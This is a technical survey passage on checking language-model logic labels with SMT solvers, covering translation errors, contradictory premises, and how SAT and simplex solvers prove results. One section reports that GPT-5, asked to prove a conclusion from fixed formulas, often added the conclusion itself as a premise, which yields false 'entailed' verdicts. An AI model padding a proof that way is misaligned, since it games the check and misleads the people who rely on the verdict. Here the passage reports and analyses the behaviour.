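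*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) later compared four formal languages across seven models. First-order logic scored highest on average, with 65.3% against 45.8% for Pyke, but the ranking varied between models and many differences were within the margin of error. Neither study had models write SMT-LIB, so they give little guidance on whether to prefer it.

When a script fails, a common remedy is to send the error message back to the model. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Draft-and-Prune*, using GPT-4o on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. With no repairs, 87.8% of the scripts ran and 36.1% of the answers were correct. Two rounds of repair raised these figures to 97.4% and 45.7%. With three rounds, 97.8% ran, but accuracy fell back to 36.5%. Evidently, a model can fix a script's syntax without translating the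 puzzle more accurately.

### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Contracts often leave out premises that an answer needs, whereas puzzles usually supply them all. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. The original labels reflect how a reader would interpret each contract. Wang and colleagues relabeled a subset using the strict definition of entailment that a solver applies. They changed 71 "entailed" labels and 18 "contradicted" labels to "unknown" (the paper uses the word "neutral") and made only 20 other changes. For some statements, they also added variants that didn't need the missing assumption, for a total of 610 examples.

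Five models then labeled the examples directly. The same models also translated them into formulas for Z3, which produced a second set of labels. The last four columns show each type of error as a percentage of all examples:

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, solver | Unknown labeled entailed, direct | Same error, solver | Entailed labeled unknown, direct | Same error, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
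| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

With the solver, every model's translations produced fewer false "entailed" labels and more false "unknown" labels, and only Claude's overall accuracy improved. Some of the losses came from scripts that were still unusable after three rounds of repair (23.6% of DeepSeek's scripts and none of Claude's). Even among DeepSeek's usable scripts, only about 59% gave the right label.

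In another condition, the models received the formulas and had to predict the label that the solver would return, without running it. Claude scored 83.0% this way, better than with the real solver, perhaps because it could fill gaps in the formulas by guessing from the names. But the models often gave labels that the real solver did not return, so their predictions can't replace running it. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch "scope laundering" and found it in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% if invalid scripts are left out.

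The right label isn't always obvious. One contract says that the recipient shall use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Wang and colleagues chose "unknown" for the claim that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, because the inference assumes that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Many readers would say the claim is entailed. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between "entailed" and "unknown".

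"Unknown" is the correct label if the user wants to know what the quoted words alone guarantee, while "entailed" is correct if the premises also include the assumption about the agreement's purpose. When a model outputs "entailed" and the solver finds the statement unknown, the model's label may be a mistake or may depend on an assumption that the user would accept. A useful check would show the user that assumption. Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of added assumptions that would change the label, so that a lawyer can accept or reject them.

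Asking the translating model to supply the assumptions itself is riskier. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for them, and for a clause about returning materials, the model added permissions and obligations that had no basis in the text.

### Comparing independent translations

One way to find a bad translation is to make several and look for disagreements. A solver can compare what the formulas mean, which matters because equivalent formulas can differ as text, as "if r, then a ≥ 11" and "not r, or a ≥ 11" do. Formulas F and G are equivalent exactly when no assignment makes one true and the other false, so the checker asserts `(not (= F G))` and looks for `unsat`.

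If the solver returns sat, the witness is a concrete case on which the translations disagree. For P4 and its reversal, one such case is a = 9 with a broken projector, which P4 forbids and the reversed formula allows. Someone who doesn't know SMT-LIB can say whether the original sentence permits a 9 o'clock meeting with a broken projector. ARc gives its users this kind of example when translations conflict.

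ARc has three language models translate each answer and, in its strictest setting, requires all three translations to agree. An and colleagues tested this setting on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, running each pair three times for a total of 1,689 decisions. ARc wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them. They report this as a soundness of 99.4%, meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals.

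ARc approved only 179 answers, and about one in 18 of those approvals was wrong, so the 99.4% soundness figure is not the share of approved answers that were correct. ARc also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report the share of correct answers approved alongside soundness. They chose soundness because a company running a chatbot wants to know how likely a request is to lead to a wrong approval. The measure also treats all verdicts other than VALID the same, so it doesn't show how well ARc separates contradicted answers from unknown ones.

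Requiring translations to agree reduced errors. With a single translation, ARc wrongly approved 27 answers and approved 28.0% of the correct ones. But three language-model judges, required to be unanimous and using no solver, came fairly close to ARc's strictest setting. Of their approvals, 92.4% were correct, compared with 94.4% for ARc, and they approved 32.4% of the correct answers. The solver's advantage was therefore modest in this test, which used policy translations that nobody had reviewed.

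Agreement is also weak evidence when the translations share a mistake. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 translate each AR-LSAT puzzle 20 times and took a majority vote on the answer, which was correct 45.1% of the time. When they first discarded translations that allowed no answer or more than one, accuracy rose to 78.4%. This works because each puzzle has exactly one correct choice, so a translation that allows two must be wrong. A checker of entailment labels can't apply the same rule, because a correct translation may neither prove nor disprove a statement. On ProofWriter, whose labels include "unknown", discarding translations made no difference, though accuracy was already 98.3%. Stronger models may not need this help even on AR-LSAT, since Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% by reasoning in words and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune, Ni and colleagues' method.

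### Checking a formula against its sentence

Back-translation checks a formula by having a model turn it into English and then comparing the result with the original sentence. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested a version in which a model turns the formula into English and back into a formula, and a solver compares the two formulas. On ProofWriter sentences, this accepted 90.3% of correct translations but rejected only 22.0% of those with a deliberate error. Because the solver doesn't use the original sentence, it misses errors that the model reproduces. For example, a model can describe a reversed implication accurately and then translate the description back into the same reversed implication.

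Another version had a language model compare the English back-translation with the original sentence, part by part. It averaged 97.6% across correct and faulty translations on the simple sentences of the PrOntoQA dataset, but only 63.8% on longer sentences. Clark and Katz used small models for these tests, so stronger ones might do better.

FOL-Proof checks a language model's formula against the original sentence without using a language model for the comparison. A hand-built grammar of English parses the sentence and derives its possible logical readings, and Z3 tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. The system accepts the formula if it matches a reading, rejects it if an exhaustive search finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

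FOL-Proof correctly classified all 2,000 pairs in a test that matched long sentences with formulas. Half of the formulas contained a single error, such as a reversed implication or an added negation. The best language-model judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones. When Clark and Katz answered puzzles only if FOL-Proof had accepted every premise and the question, all their answers were right. But they could answer only 25.5% of ProofWriter, 56.7% of PrOntoQA and 70.2% of a third dataset, RuleTaker, because a single unaccepted premise was enough to leave a puzzle unanswered.

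FOL-Proof works on a controlled fragment of English and has no arithmetic, so it could not check P2 in the meeting example. It also accepts any reading that the grammar allows, including ones the writer did not intend. For example, "Some reviewer read every paper" can mean that one reviewer read them all or that each paper had some reviewer. FOL-Proof would accept a formula for the wrong reading, which could produce a wrong label.

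Raza and Milic-Frayling's check works on any formula the solver can handle, including arithmetic. For each premise, a language model writes one example that the premise should allow and one that it should forbid, and the solver tests both against the formula. For P4, an allowed example is a broken projector with a first meeting at 11, and a forbidden one is a broken projector with a first meeting at 9. The reversed formula allows both, so it fails. With GPT-4 and corrected answer keys, every answer that passed the check was right, but only 21.7% of AR-LSAT puzzles and 75.2% of ProofWriter puzzles passed. The check misses errors that the chosen examples don't cover. It also misses errors that appear in both the formula and the example, as happened with "Fiona is quiet".

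### What human reviewers add

ARc lets people inspect the formulas before it uses them. It displays each rule in "if … then …" English, using fixed templates so that a language model cannot introduce new mistakes at this stage. It also uses a solver to generate test cases. An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy with 62 test statements. Before the review, ARc wrongly approved two answers and approved 25.0% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it made no wrong approvals and approved 45.5% of the correct answers. The review took several hours of work. The reviewers had already seen some of the test statements, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

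In one case, the reviewers found an exception stated far from its rule. Early in the policy, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later sentence gives refunds to people who were denied boarding. ARc had translated both sentences as rules without exceptions, so its formulas ruled out any passenger being denied boarding on a flight that operated. The reviewers could fix this by reading the policy as a whole.

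The policy itself was also ambiguous. It offers a possible refund when a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but does not specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. A formula that includes these passengers and one that excludes them both fit the sentence, so only the airline can say which one the script should use.

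## Testing one label with three solver queries

Once the premises P and the statement q are written as formulas, a checker can work out the correct label by asking a solver whether P can be true on its own, whether P and q can be true together, and whether P and not-q can be true together. The checker then compares it with the model's label.

### The queries and their outcomes

One SMT-LIB script can ask all three questions. The command `push` marks a point in the script, and `pop` deletes every assertion added since that point, so the solver forgets q before it receives not-q. For q1 ("the second meeting starts at 11 or later"), these lines replace the last two lines of the earlier script:

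```
(check-sat)                                     ; P alone
(push 1) (assert q1) (check-sat) (pop 1)        ; P with q1
(push 1) (assert (not q1)) (check-sat) (pop 1)  ; P with not-q1
```

The solver prints `sat`, `sat` and `unsat`, so q1 is entailed. If the solver decides every query, only four outcomes are possible:

| P alone | P with q | P with not-q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | unsat | unsat | no label is meaningful |
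| sat | sat | unsat | entailed |
| sat | unsat | sat | contradicted |
| sat | sat | sat | unknown |

Three answers of sat or unsat could combine in eight ways, but the other four combinations cannot occur when the checker works correctly. Any assignment that makes P true also makes q either true or false, so if P is satisfiable, at least one of the other two queries must return sat. If P is unsatisfiable, both must return unsat, because adding a formula cannot make P satisfiable. If the solver returns one of these four combinations, that points to a fault in the checker. For example, if a language model wrote the negation of "a ≥ 11" as "a < 9", the solver would return sat for P and unsat for both of the other queries.

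In the meeting example, P alone is satisfiable, with a = 9, b = 11 and a working projector as a witness. The other queries give these results for the first four statements:

| Statement | P with the statement | P with its negation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1: b ≥ 11 | sat: a = 9, b = 11, r false | unsat: P1 and P2 require b ≥ 11 | entailed |
| q2: a ≥ 11 | unsat: P2 then requires b ≥ 13, but P3 requires b ≤ 12 | sat: a = 9, b = 11, r false | contradicted |
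| q3: r | unsat: P4 then requires a ≥ 11, so P2 and P3 clash as for q2 | sat: a = 9, b = 11, r false | contradicted |
| q4: a = 9 | sat: a = 9, b = 11, r false | sat: a = 10, b = 12, r false | unknown |

The first witness makes each statement either true or false, so it answers one of the two remaining queries for that statement. With a = 9, b = 11 and a working projector, q1 and q4 are true, and q2 and q3 are false. The checker then only has to test P separately with not-q1, q2, q3 and not-q4, so four labels take five solver runs instead of nine.

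### Testing only the model's commitment

A simpler check gives the solver both P and the model's commitment, and accepts the label if the two are consistent. Salla and colleagues designed this check to find conflicts among a model's answers to several questions, but it is much weaker as a test of a single label.

If a model labels q3 "entailed", its commitment is r. P with r is unsatisfiable, so the check catches the error. If the model labels q4 "entailed", its commitment is a = 9. This is consistent with P, so the label passes, even though it is wrong because the first meeting could also start at 10. If the model labels q1 "unknown", it has no commitment, so the solver receives only P. P is satisfiable, so the label passes regardless of the content of q1. A model could therefore pass this check every time by labeling everything "unknown".

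There are six ways to confuse the three labels:

| Model's label | Correct label | Example | Commitment check | Result that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailed | contradicted | q3 | catches it | P with q is unsat |
| entailed | unknown | q4 | misses it | P with not-q is sat |
| contradicted | entailed | q1 | catches it | P with not-q is unsat |
| contradicted | unknown | q4 | misses it | P with q is sat |
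| unknown | entailed | q1 | misses it | P with not-q is unsat |
| unknown | contradicted | q3 | misses it | P with q is unsat |

The commitment check catches an error only when the model's label is the opposite of the correct one. When it catches one and P is satisfiable, the solver has already found the correct label. For q3, P with r is unsatisfiable, so q3 is contradicted. The simplest version of Salla and colleagues' system instead falls back to "unknown", which is also wrong for q3.

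Opposite labels seem to be the rarest kind of error. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, write a proof and then a verdict for puzzles from FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA. Their percentages imply about 670 wrong verdicts out of 3,085. In nearly 590 of these, the model answered "unknown" although the premises settled the question. In about 54, it gave a definite label where "unknown" was correct. In about 29, or 4%, it gave the opposite of the correct label. A commitment check would have missed the other 96% even with perfect translations.

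The mix of errors depends on the task. On the non-disclosure agreements described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often labeled a statement "entailed" when the correct label was "unknown", an error the commitment check also misses.

A sat result for P with q shows only that q is possible. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish using a solver to show that q is possible from using it to prove that q has to be true, and they train language models to choose between the two.

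Running only the query with not-q is also insufficient, because a sat result rules out "entailed" but doesn't distinguish "contradicted" from "unknown". Ganguly and colleagues give an example from FOLIO in which the question is whether Tom will rent at the Olive Garden. Monthly rent there is $2,000, the deposit is at least one month's rent, and Tom rents only where the deposit is below $1,500. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used Z3 to check whether the premises were consistent with Tom *not* renting there. Z3 returned sat, and the model answered "uncertain". After training, the model also checked whether the premises were consistent with Tom renting there, got unsat and correctly answered "false".

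The share of this model's solver calls that returned unsat rose from 12.3% to 35.3% with training. The increase is consistent with the model testing negations more often, but it doesn't prove that the model reasons better, because a script with contradictory premises also returns unsat.

### Why the premises come first

Suppose the organizer adds a fifth premise, "The first meeting starts at 11 or later". The second meeting must then start at 13 or later, which contradicts P3, so the five premises are unsatisfiable. Adding any other formula leaves them unsatisfiable.

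A checker tests r, "the projector is broken", by first querying P with not-r. The solver returns unsat, so the checker reports "entailed". It would report the same for "the projector works" and for "the first meeting starts at 500". If it first queried P with the statement itself, it would report all three as contradicted. Because P is inconsistent, the label depends only on the order of the queries. Logicians call such an entailment vacuous.

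If a checker always runs both statement queries, a separate query on P adds no information, because two unsat results already show that P is unsatisfiable. It is still best to run the query on P first. Its result applies to every statement about the same premises, its witness makes some later runs unnecessary, and a checker that stops at the first proof would otherwise miss the inconsistency.

Canoğlu and Qara's system stops at the first proof. It has three stages:

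1. A language model writes a proof as a series of steps and gives a verdict.
2. The theorem prover Prover9 checks whether each step follows from the premises and earlier steps that it cites.
3. If the model's verdict was "unknown", the system tries to prove q from the premises and the confirmed steps. If that fails, it tries to prove not-q. The first success sets the new label.

The third stage changed 378 labels, 326 of them correctly and 52 incorrectly. Canoğlu and Qara then used Z3 to test the formulas behind each change. In 41 of the 52 wrong cases, the premises and confirmed steps were together unsatisfiable. Because the system tried q first, all 41 labels became "entailed". The correct label was "contradicted" in 28 of these cases and "unknown" in the other 13.

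Another 28 changes rested on unsatisfiable formulas but happened to be correct because the statement was entailed, which brings the total number of vacuous changes to 69. If the system had tried not-q first, all 69 labels would have become "contradicted", and 28 of them would again have been correct, but for different statements.

### How a contradiction gets into the formulas

One of the 41 wrong changes came from a ProverQA puzzle that GPT-5 Nano translated. The question was whether Michelle is creative, and the relevant premises lead to a contradiction as follows:

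1. Michelle pursues her passions, and this makes her open-minded.
2. She is curious or explores new ideas. She doesn't explore new ideas, so she is curious.
3. If she is open-minded, she is either curious or able to find unique solutions, but not both. So she cannot find unique solutions.
4. If she did exactly one of two things, embracing uncertainty or thinking outside the box, she could find unique solutions. She embraces uncertainty, so she must also think outside the box.
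5. Everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. Michelle cannot.

GPT-5 Nano translated the "either … or" in step 5 as an inclusive "or". Under that reading, thinking outside the box is enough for Michelle to be able to express herself, which contradicts the premise that she cannot. The "or" in ProverQA is meant to be exclusive, which only implies that Michelle also brings joy to adults. The premises are then satisfiable and, together with the puzzle's other premises, they entail that she is *not* creative, but the system used the faulty formulas and reported that she is.

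Mistranslating "or" as inclusive can weaken or strengthen the premises, depending on where the "or" occurs. In the previous section's example of Ana and Ben, this error removed information and changed "contradicted" to "unknown". Here the "or" is in the "if" part of a rule, so the inclusive version applies to more people and makes the premises stronger.

In 56 of the 69 vacuous changes, the translated premises were unsatisfiable from the start. Seventeen of these involved an "either … or" that should have been exclusive. In the other 13 changes, the contradiction appeared only when the system added a step that Prover9 had confirmed. Some of these steps were remarks about the proof rather than claims about the puzzle. One such remark, "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice", became a formula that can never be true. A checker must therefore query P again whenever it adds a premise.

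The puzzles can also contain errors. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to prove the conclusion of each of 203 FOLIO problems in one run and its negation in another. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and the prompt. A language-model judge attributed most of these cases to the dataset, finding contradictory premises in seven problems and a wrong label in an eighth. Excluding those eight left at most four such cases in any condition. Even a perfect translation of a contradictory text is unsatisfiable, so an unsatisfiable result can reveal a contradiction in the text.

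### Refusing to label contradictory premises

Canoğlu and Qara calculated what would happen if their system left a label unchanged whenever the formulas were unsatisfiable. On ProverQA, 96.4% of label changes (133 of 138) would be correct, up from 78.4%, but overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points.

The fall comes from how benchmarks score answers. The rule would cancel 66 vacuous changes on ProverQA and restore the model's original "unknown". The vacuous label was correct in 27 of these cases, "unknown" was correct in 11, and both were wrong in the remaining 28. The system would therefore have a net loss of 16 correct answers out of 1,050, or 1.5%.

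This is a poor reason for a checker to keep vacuous labels. Only 41% of the 66 were correct, and a user could not tell which. A system gets benchmark credit for correctly guessing "entailed", but people use a checker to find out which labels have support. The checker should instead report that the premises contradict each other. Restoring "unknown" wouldn't be quite right, because unsatisfiable formulas don't support that label any more than the other two.

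### Testing for contradictions in theorem provers

Theorem provers can run a similar test by trying to prove a contradiction. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a system that replaces the conclusion with "False" and tries to prove it from the premises. If the prover succeeds, the premises are contradictory, and a language model revises them. If the prover fails, the premises may still be contradictory, because it may have missed the proof. A solver's sat result is stronger evidence that the premises are consistent, because it comes with a witness.

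A variant in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) takes a finished proof and replaces its goal with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the goal, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The project added this check after formalizing a result about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The formal statement had passed a back-translation test, but a review of the proof found that two of its assumptions contradicted each other. Back-translation compares meanings, so it can easily miss a contradiction between assumptions that each look correct.

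Neither kind of test shows that the premises are the right ones. Apart from the 41 vacuous ones, the wrong label changes, including all six on FOLIO, came from satisfiable formulas with the wrong meaning. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 a fixed set of formulas and asked it to write the proof. They examined 105 cases in which it had added premises of its own. In 12 cases, the added premise caused a contradiction, which a query on P would expose. In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as a premise, which can produce a false "entailed".

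If the original premises P neither entail nor contradict the conclusion q, adding q to P keeps P satisfiable. P with not-q then becomes unsatisfiable, because P now contains q, so the three queries wrongly give "entailed". Kim and colleagues caught these additions by comparing the list of premises before and after the proof, which needs no solver.

### Separate statuses for contradictory premises and undecided runs

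Ganguly and colleagues define five statuses for a statement, so that neither a contradiction in the premises nor a failed run has to share a name with one of the three labels:

| Status in Sequent-Prover | Solver results | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent context | P is unsat | none |
| Entailed | P is sat, P with not-q is unsat | entailed |
| Contradictory | P is sat, P with q is unsat | contradicted |
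| Possible but not forced | P, P with q and P with not-q are all sat | unknown |
| Unresolved | a timeout, an "unknown" from the solver, a crash or a script error prevents a verdict | none |

Each status calls for a different response. "Possible but not forced" is a final answer about the premises as written. "Inconsistent context" means someone should look for a mistake in the translation or a contradiction in the text. If the status is "unresolved", the system can repair the script or allow the solver more time. The scheme doesn't record what a half-finished test has already ruled out.

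Canoğlu and Qara also tested a baseline that translates the whole problem once and tries to prove both q and not-q. It returns "uncertain" unless exactly one proof succeeds. This avoids the false "entailed" labels that contradictory premises would otherwise cause. However, "uncertain" can mean that the premises leave q open, that they contradict each other, or that the prover failed to find a proof in time.

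In two examples that Ganguly and colleagues selected, their trained 4-billion-parameter model used the "inconsistent" signal well. One example was a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules, and "self-contradiction" was a possible answer. Z3 returned unsat for both the statement and its negation, so the model queried the premises alone, got unsat again and gave the correct answer.

In the other example, from FOLIO, the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but no premise rules out a rabbit being a turtle. The model first got sat for both the statement and its negation, which already established the label "unknown", but it continued. It added premises stating that the categories don't overlap, and eventually both queries returned unsat. It then tested the enlarged set of premises, found it unsatisfiable, removed its additions and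 answered "uncertain", which matches the dataset's label. The unsat results showed only that some formulas conflicted, so the model still had to judge which ones to remove.

Wang and colleagues automate that choice in their soft-logic system. If P is unsatisfiable, the system looks for a satisfiable subset of the formulas with the highest total weight and answers the question from that subset. The weights are either equal or based on the language model's confidence when generating each formula.

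This method always produces satisfiable premises, but they may not be the ones the user meant. In the meeting example with the fifth premise, "The first meeting starts at 11 or later", deleting P2, P3 or the new premise would remove the contradiction, and with equal weights all three choices are equally good. Deleting the new premise makes "the projector is broken" contradicted, while deleting P2 or P3 makes it unknown. Weights based on confidence would break the tie, but a language model can write a wrong formula confidently. If the organizer wrote all five premises, only the organizer can say which one to drop.

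## How SAT and linear-arithmetic solvers reach a verdict and prove it

The three queries give the right label for a set of formulas only if every sat or unsat answer is correct. Solvers reach these answers without trying every assignment, and the record of their search can serve as a proof that another program can check.

### Learning from a conflict

Modern SAT solvers mostly use conflict-driven clause learning. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates proofs with four clauses that also show how this search works:

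- Clause 1: x or y
- Clause 2: x or not y
- Clause 3: not x or y
- Clause 4: not x or not y

A solver could handle them like this:

1. Decide: no clause forces a value yet, so the solver guesses that x is false.
2. Propagate: with x false, clause 1 can hold only if y is true.
3. Meet a conflict: with x false and y true, clause 2 fails.
4. Learn: clauses 1 and 2 caused the failure. One of them requires x when y is false and the other when y is true, so together they imply x. The solver adds "x" as clause 5.
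5. Backtrack: the solver withdraws its guess. Clause 5 now makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails. No guess remains to withdraw, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Without clause 4, the last step would have ended with x and y both true. That assignment satisfies the other clauses, so it is a witness.

Learning helps more in long formulas. Suppose the solver had guessed twenty other variables before x. Clause 5 mentions none of them, so the solver can go back past all twenty guesses at once, and it will never try x false again. A search without learning could repeat the same failure under each of about a million combinations of the earlier guesses.

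### Dividing the work between logic and arithmetic

An SMT solver adds an arithmetic procedure to this search. The usual design is called DPLL(T), after an early SAT algorithm (DPLL) and the background theory (T). For q3 ("the projector is broken"), the solver has to decide whether r is compatible with the four premises:

1. The propositional part treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable. P1, P2, P3 and r must all be true, and P4 then forces a ≥ 11.
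2. The arithmetic part receives a ≥ 9, b − a ≥ 2, b ≤ 12 and a ≥ 11. It reports that the last three clash, because a first meeting at 11 pushes the second to 13.
3. The propositional part adds this clash as a clause: "not (b − a ≥ 2), or not (b ≤ 12), or not (a ≥ 11)".
4. P2 and P3 make the first two parts of the new clause false, so a ≥ 11 must be false. But P4 and r require it to be true. The solver made no guesses, so it returns unsat.

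The reported clash leaves out a ≥ 9. A clause that included it would also be correct but would rule out fewer combinations. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, Dutertre and de Moura (2006) call minimal explanations "critical" and report that their own solvers improved dramatically once they produced such explanations.

The arithmetic part of a solver commonly tests the inequalities chosen so far after each guess, rather than waiting for a complete assignment, so that an impossible combination ends the search early (Monniaux, 2016, *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*).

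### The simplex method inside an SMT solver

Dutertre and de Moura's method for the arithmetic part is a form of simplex, an algorithm originally designed for optimization. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, nearly every leading SMT solver uses this method as the core of its linear arithmetic. In the original tests, with a one-hour limit per problem, it left 62 of 1,343 problems unsolved, compared with 229 for the researchers' earlier solver Yices.

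The method gives each sum or difference in the formulas its own variable. In the meeting example, let s = b − a. Every inequality is then a lower or upper bound on a single variable. P1 is a ≥ 9, P2 is s ≥ 2 and P3 is b ≤ 12. The solver keeps a current value for each variable, and these values always satisfy s = b − a. When a value violates a bound, the solver adjusts the values to repair the violation.

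To test whether the premises entail q1 ("the second meeting starts at 11 or later"), the solver first satisfies the premises and then adds not-q1, which for whole hours is b ≤ 10:

| New bound | a | b | s | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | starts with every value at 0 |
| a ≥ 9 | 9 | 0 | −9 | raises a to 9 and recalculates s |
| s ≥ 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 | raises b, since a cannot go any lower |
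| b ≤ 12 | 9 | 11 | 2 | changes nothing, since 11 is allowed |
| b ≤ 10 | 9 | 11 | 2 | finds no repair and returns unsat |

After the third bound, b ≤ 12, the values a = 9 and b = 11 are a witness for the arithmetic premises. When the solver raised b to satisfy the bound s ≥ 2, it also rearranged the equation to b = a + s, an operation called pivoting. In the last step, the solver could lower b only by lowering a or s, but both are already at their lower bounds.

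With more equations, repairing one variable can push another out of bounds. Dutertre and de Moura avoid endless repairs by always choosing the first suitable variable in a fixed order, and they prove that the procedure terminates. Withdrawing a guess takes little computation because the solver only has to restore the old bounds and can keep its equations and the values from its last successful check.

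### Farkas certificates

The last row of the table also provides a short proof. The bounds that blocked the repair are a ≥ 9, b − a ≥ 2 and b ≤ 10, or equivalently −b ≥ −10. Adding them gives:

```
      a  >=   9
  b - a  >=   2
     -b  >= -10
  -------------
      0  >=   1
```

The variables cancel and leave a false inequality, so no values of a and b satisfy all three. Here each inequality has a multiplier of 1. In general, the solver supplies a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, and these multipliers form a Farkas certificate. By Farkas' lemma, multipliers that produce such a contradiction exist whenever a finite set of such inequalities has no solution in real numbers.

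An example from Monniaux needs different multipliers. Three of its constraints are 2x + 3y ≤ 18, 2x − 5y ≤ 2 and x + y ≥ 20. Multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives 16x + 16y ≤ 128, so x + y is at most 8, which contradicts the third. The multipliers have to be found by search, but can be checked with only multiplication and addition.

The proof for q1 also works if the start times are real numbers. Then not-q1 is b < 11, and the same addition gives 0 > 0, which is also false. The solver handles the strict inequality by treating b < 11 as b ≤ 11 − δ, where δ stands for an arbitrarily small positive amount.

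### Whole numbers and the trap of the wrong type

When the variables must be whole numbers, solvers usually start by looking for a solution in real numbers. If there is none, there is no whole-number solution either. If the values they find are all whole, the problem is solved. Otherwise, they have to rule out the fractional solution without ruling out any whole-number solution.

Consider the statement "The meetings start exactly two hours apart, and their start times average 10:30". In formulas, b − a = 2 and a + b = 21. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2a = 19, so the only real solution is a = 9.5 and b = 11.5. This satisfies every premise except the requirement that meetings start on the hour. Because a real solution exists, no Farkas certificate can refute the statement on its own. The solver has two main options:

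- Branching splits the problem into a ≤ 9 and a ≥ 10, which together cover every whole number. In the first case 2a is at most 18, and in the second it is at least 20. Both contradict 2a = 19, and each contradiction has its own Farkas certificate.
- A cut is a new inequality that holds for every whole-number solution but excludes the fractional one. From 2a ≤ 19, the solver gets a ≤ 9.5 and rounds this down to a ≤ 9. From 2a ≥ 19, it gets a ≥ 10, and the two results clash.

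Branching alone may never end if the variables have no bounds. For example, the equation 2a − 2b = 1 has no whole-number solution because its left side is always even, but splitting the ranges of a and b always leaves a part with a fractional solution. Dutertre and de Moura combine branching with cuts, which they found much faster in several cases. The premises of the meeting example limit both start times to between 9 and 12, so only a few splits are possible.

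A solver takes these extra steps only for variables that the script declares as whole numbers. Take the statement "The first meeting starts strictly between 9 and 10". Over whole hours, a > 9 means a ≥ 10 and a < 10 means a ≤ 9, so the statement is contradicted. If the script declares both start times as `Real` instead of `Int`, the results change:

| Declared type | P with the statement | P with its negation | Label |
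|---|---|---|---|
| `Int` | unsat | sat: a = 9, b = 11 | contradicted |
| `Real` | sat: a = 9.5, b = 11.5 | sat: a = 9, b = 11 | unknown |

The wrong type alone is enough to produce a false claim of satisfiability, even though the solver's verdict is correct for the formulas it received. Substituting the witness into those formulas doesn't reveal the error, because none of them requires meetings to start on the hour. A reader would have to compare 9.5 with the original text to find the error.

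Replacing whole numbers with real numbers, like dropping a premise, can only add satisfying assignments, so any unsat result over real numbers also holds for whole numbers.

### What a solver can decide, and at what cost

A problem is decidable if some program would always give the correct answer with enough time and memory. This depends on which kinds of formula the script uses:

| Formulas | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
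|---|---|---|
| Propositional, two literals per clause | yes | proportional to the formula's length |
| Propositional, clauses of any length | yes | exponential for known methods |
| Linear arithmetic without quantifiers | yes | exponential for known methods |
| Linear arithmetic with quantifiers | yes | higher still |
| Products of unknown real numbers, without quantifiers | yes | very high for the standard complete method |
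| Products of unknown whole numbers | no | no limit |
| Quantifiers over arbitrary properties and functions | no | no limit |

Quantifiers are expressions such as "for every" and "there is". In pure linear arithmetic, a solver can remove them. Monniaux reduces "for every y, if y ≥ x then y ≥ 1" to x ≥ 1. No such method works for all statements about arbitrary properties and functions. If a rule covers a fixed list of employees, a translator can avoid the quantifier by writing the rule once for each person. A solver may still answer many questions in the two undecidable rows, but no solver can answer all of them.

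The 2025 results of SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, give an idea of the practical difference quantifiers make, though its problems are often much harder than a leave policy. On linear whole-number problems without quantifiers, OpenSMT found valid witnesses for 3,975 of 4,158 satisfiable problems and timed out on the other 183 (SMT-COMP, 2025). With quantifiers, the best solver left 66 of 300 problems undecided after 20 minutes each (SMT-COMP, 2025).

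A formula's length is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues show that, on random formulas with 75 variables, a solver makes the most guesses near the turning point of 4.26 clauses per variable. Denser formulas are longer but easier. The pigeonhole formulas described earlier are hard instead because clause learning needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the formula's size to prove them unsatisfiable.

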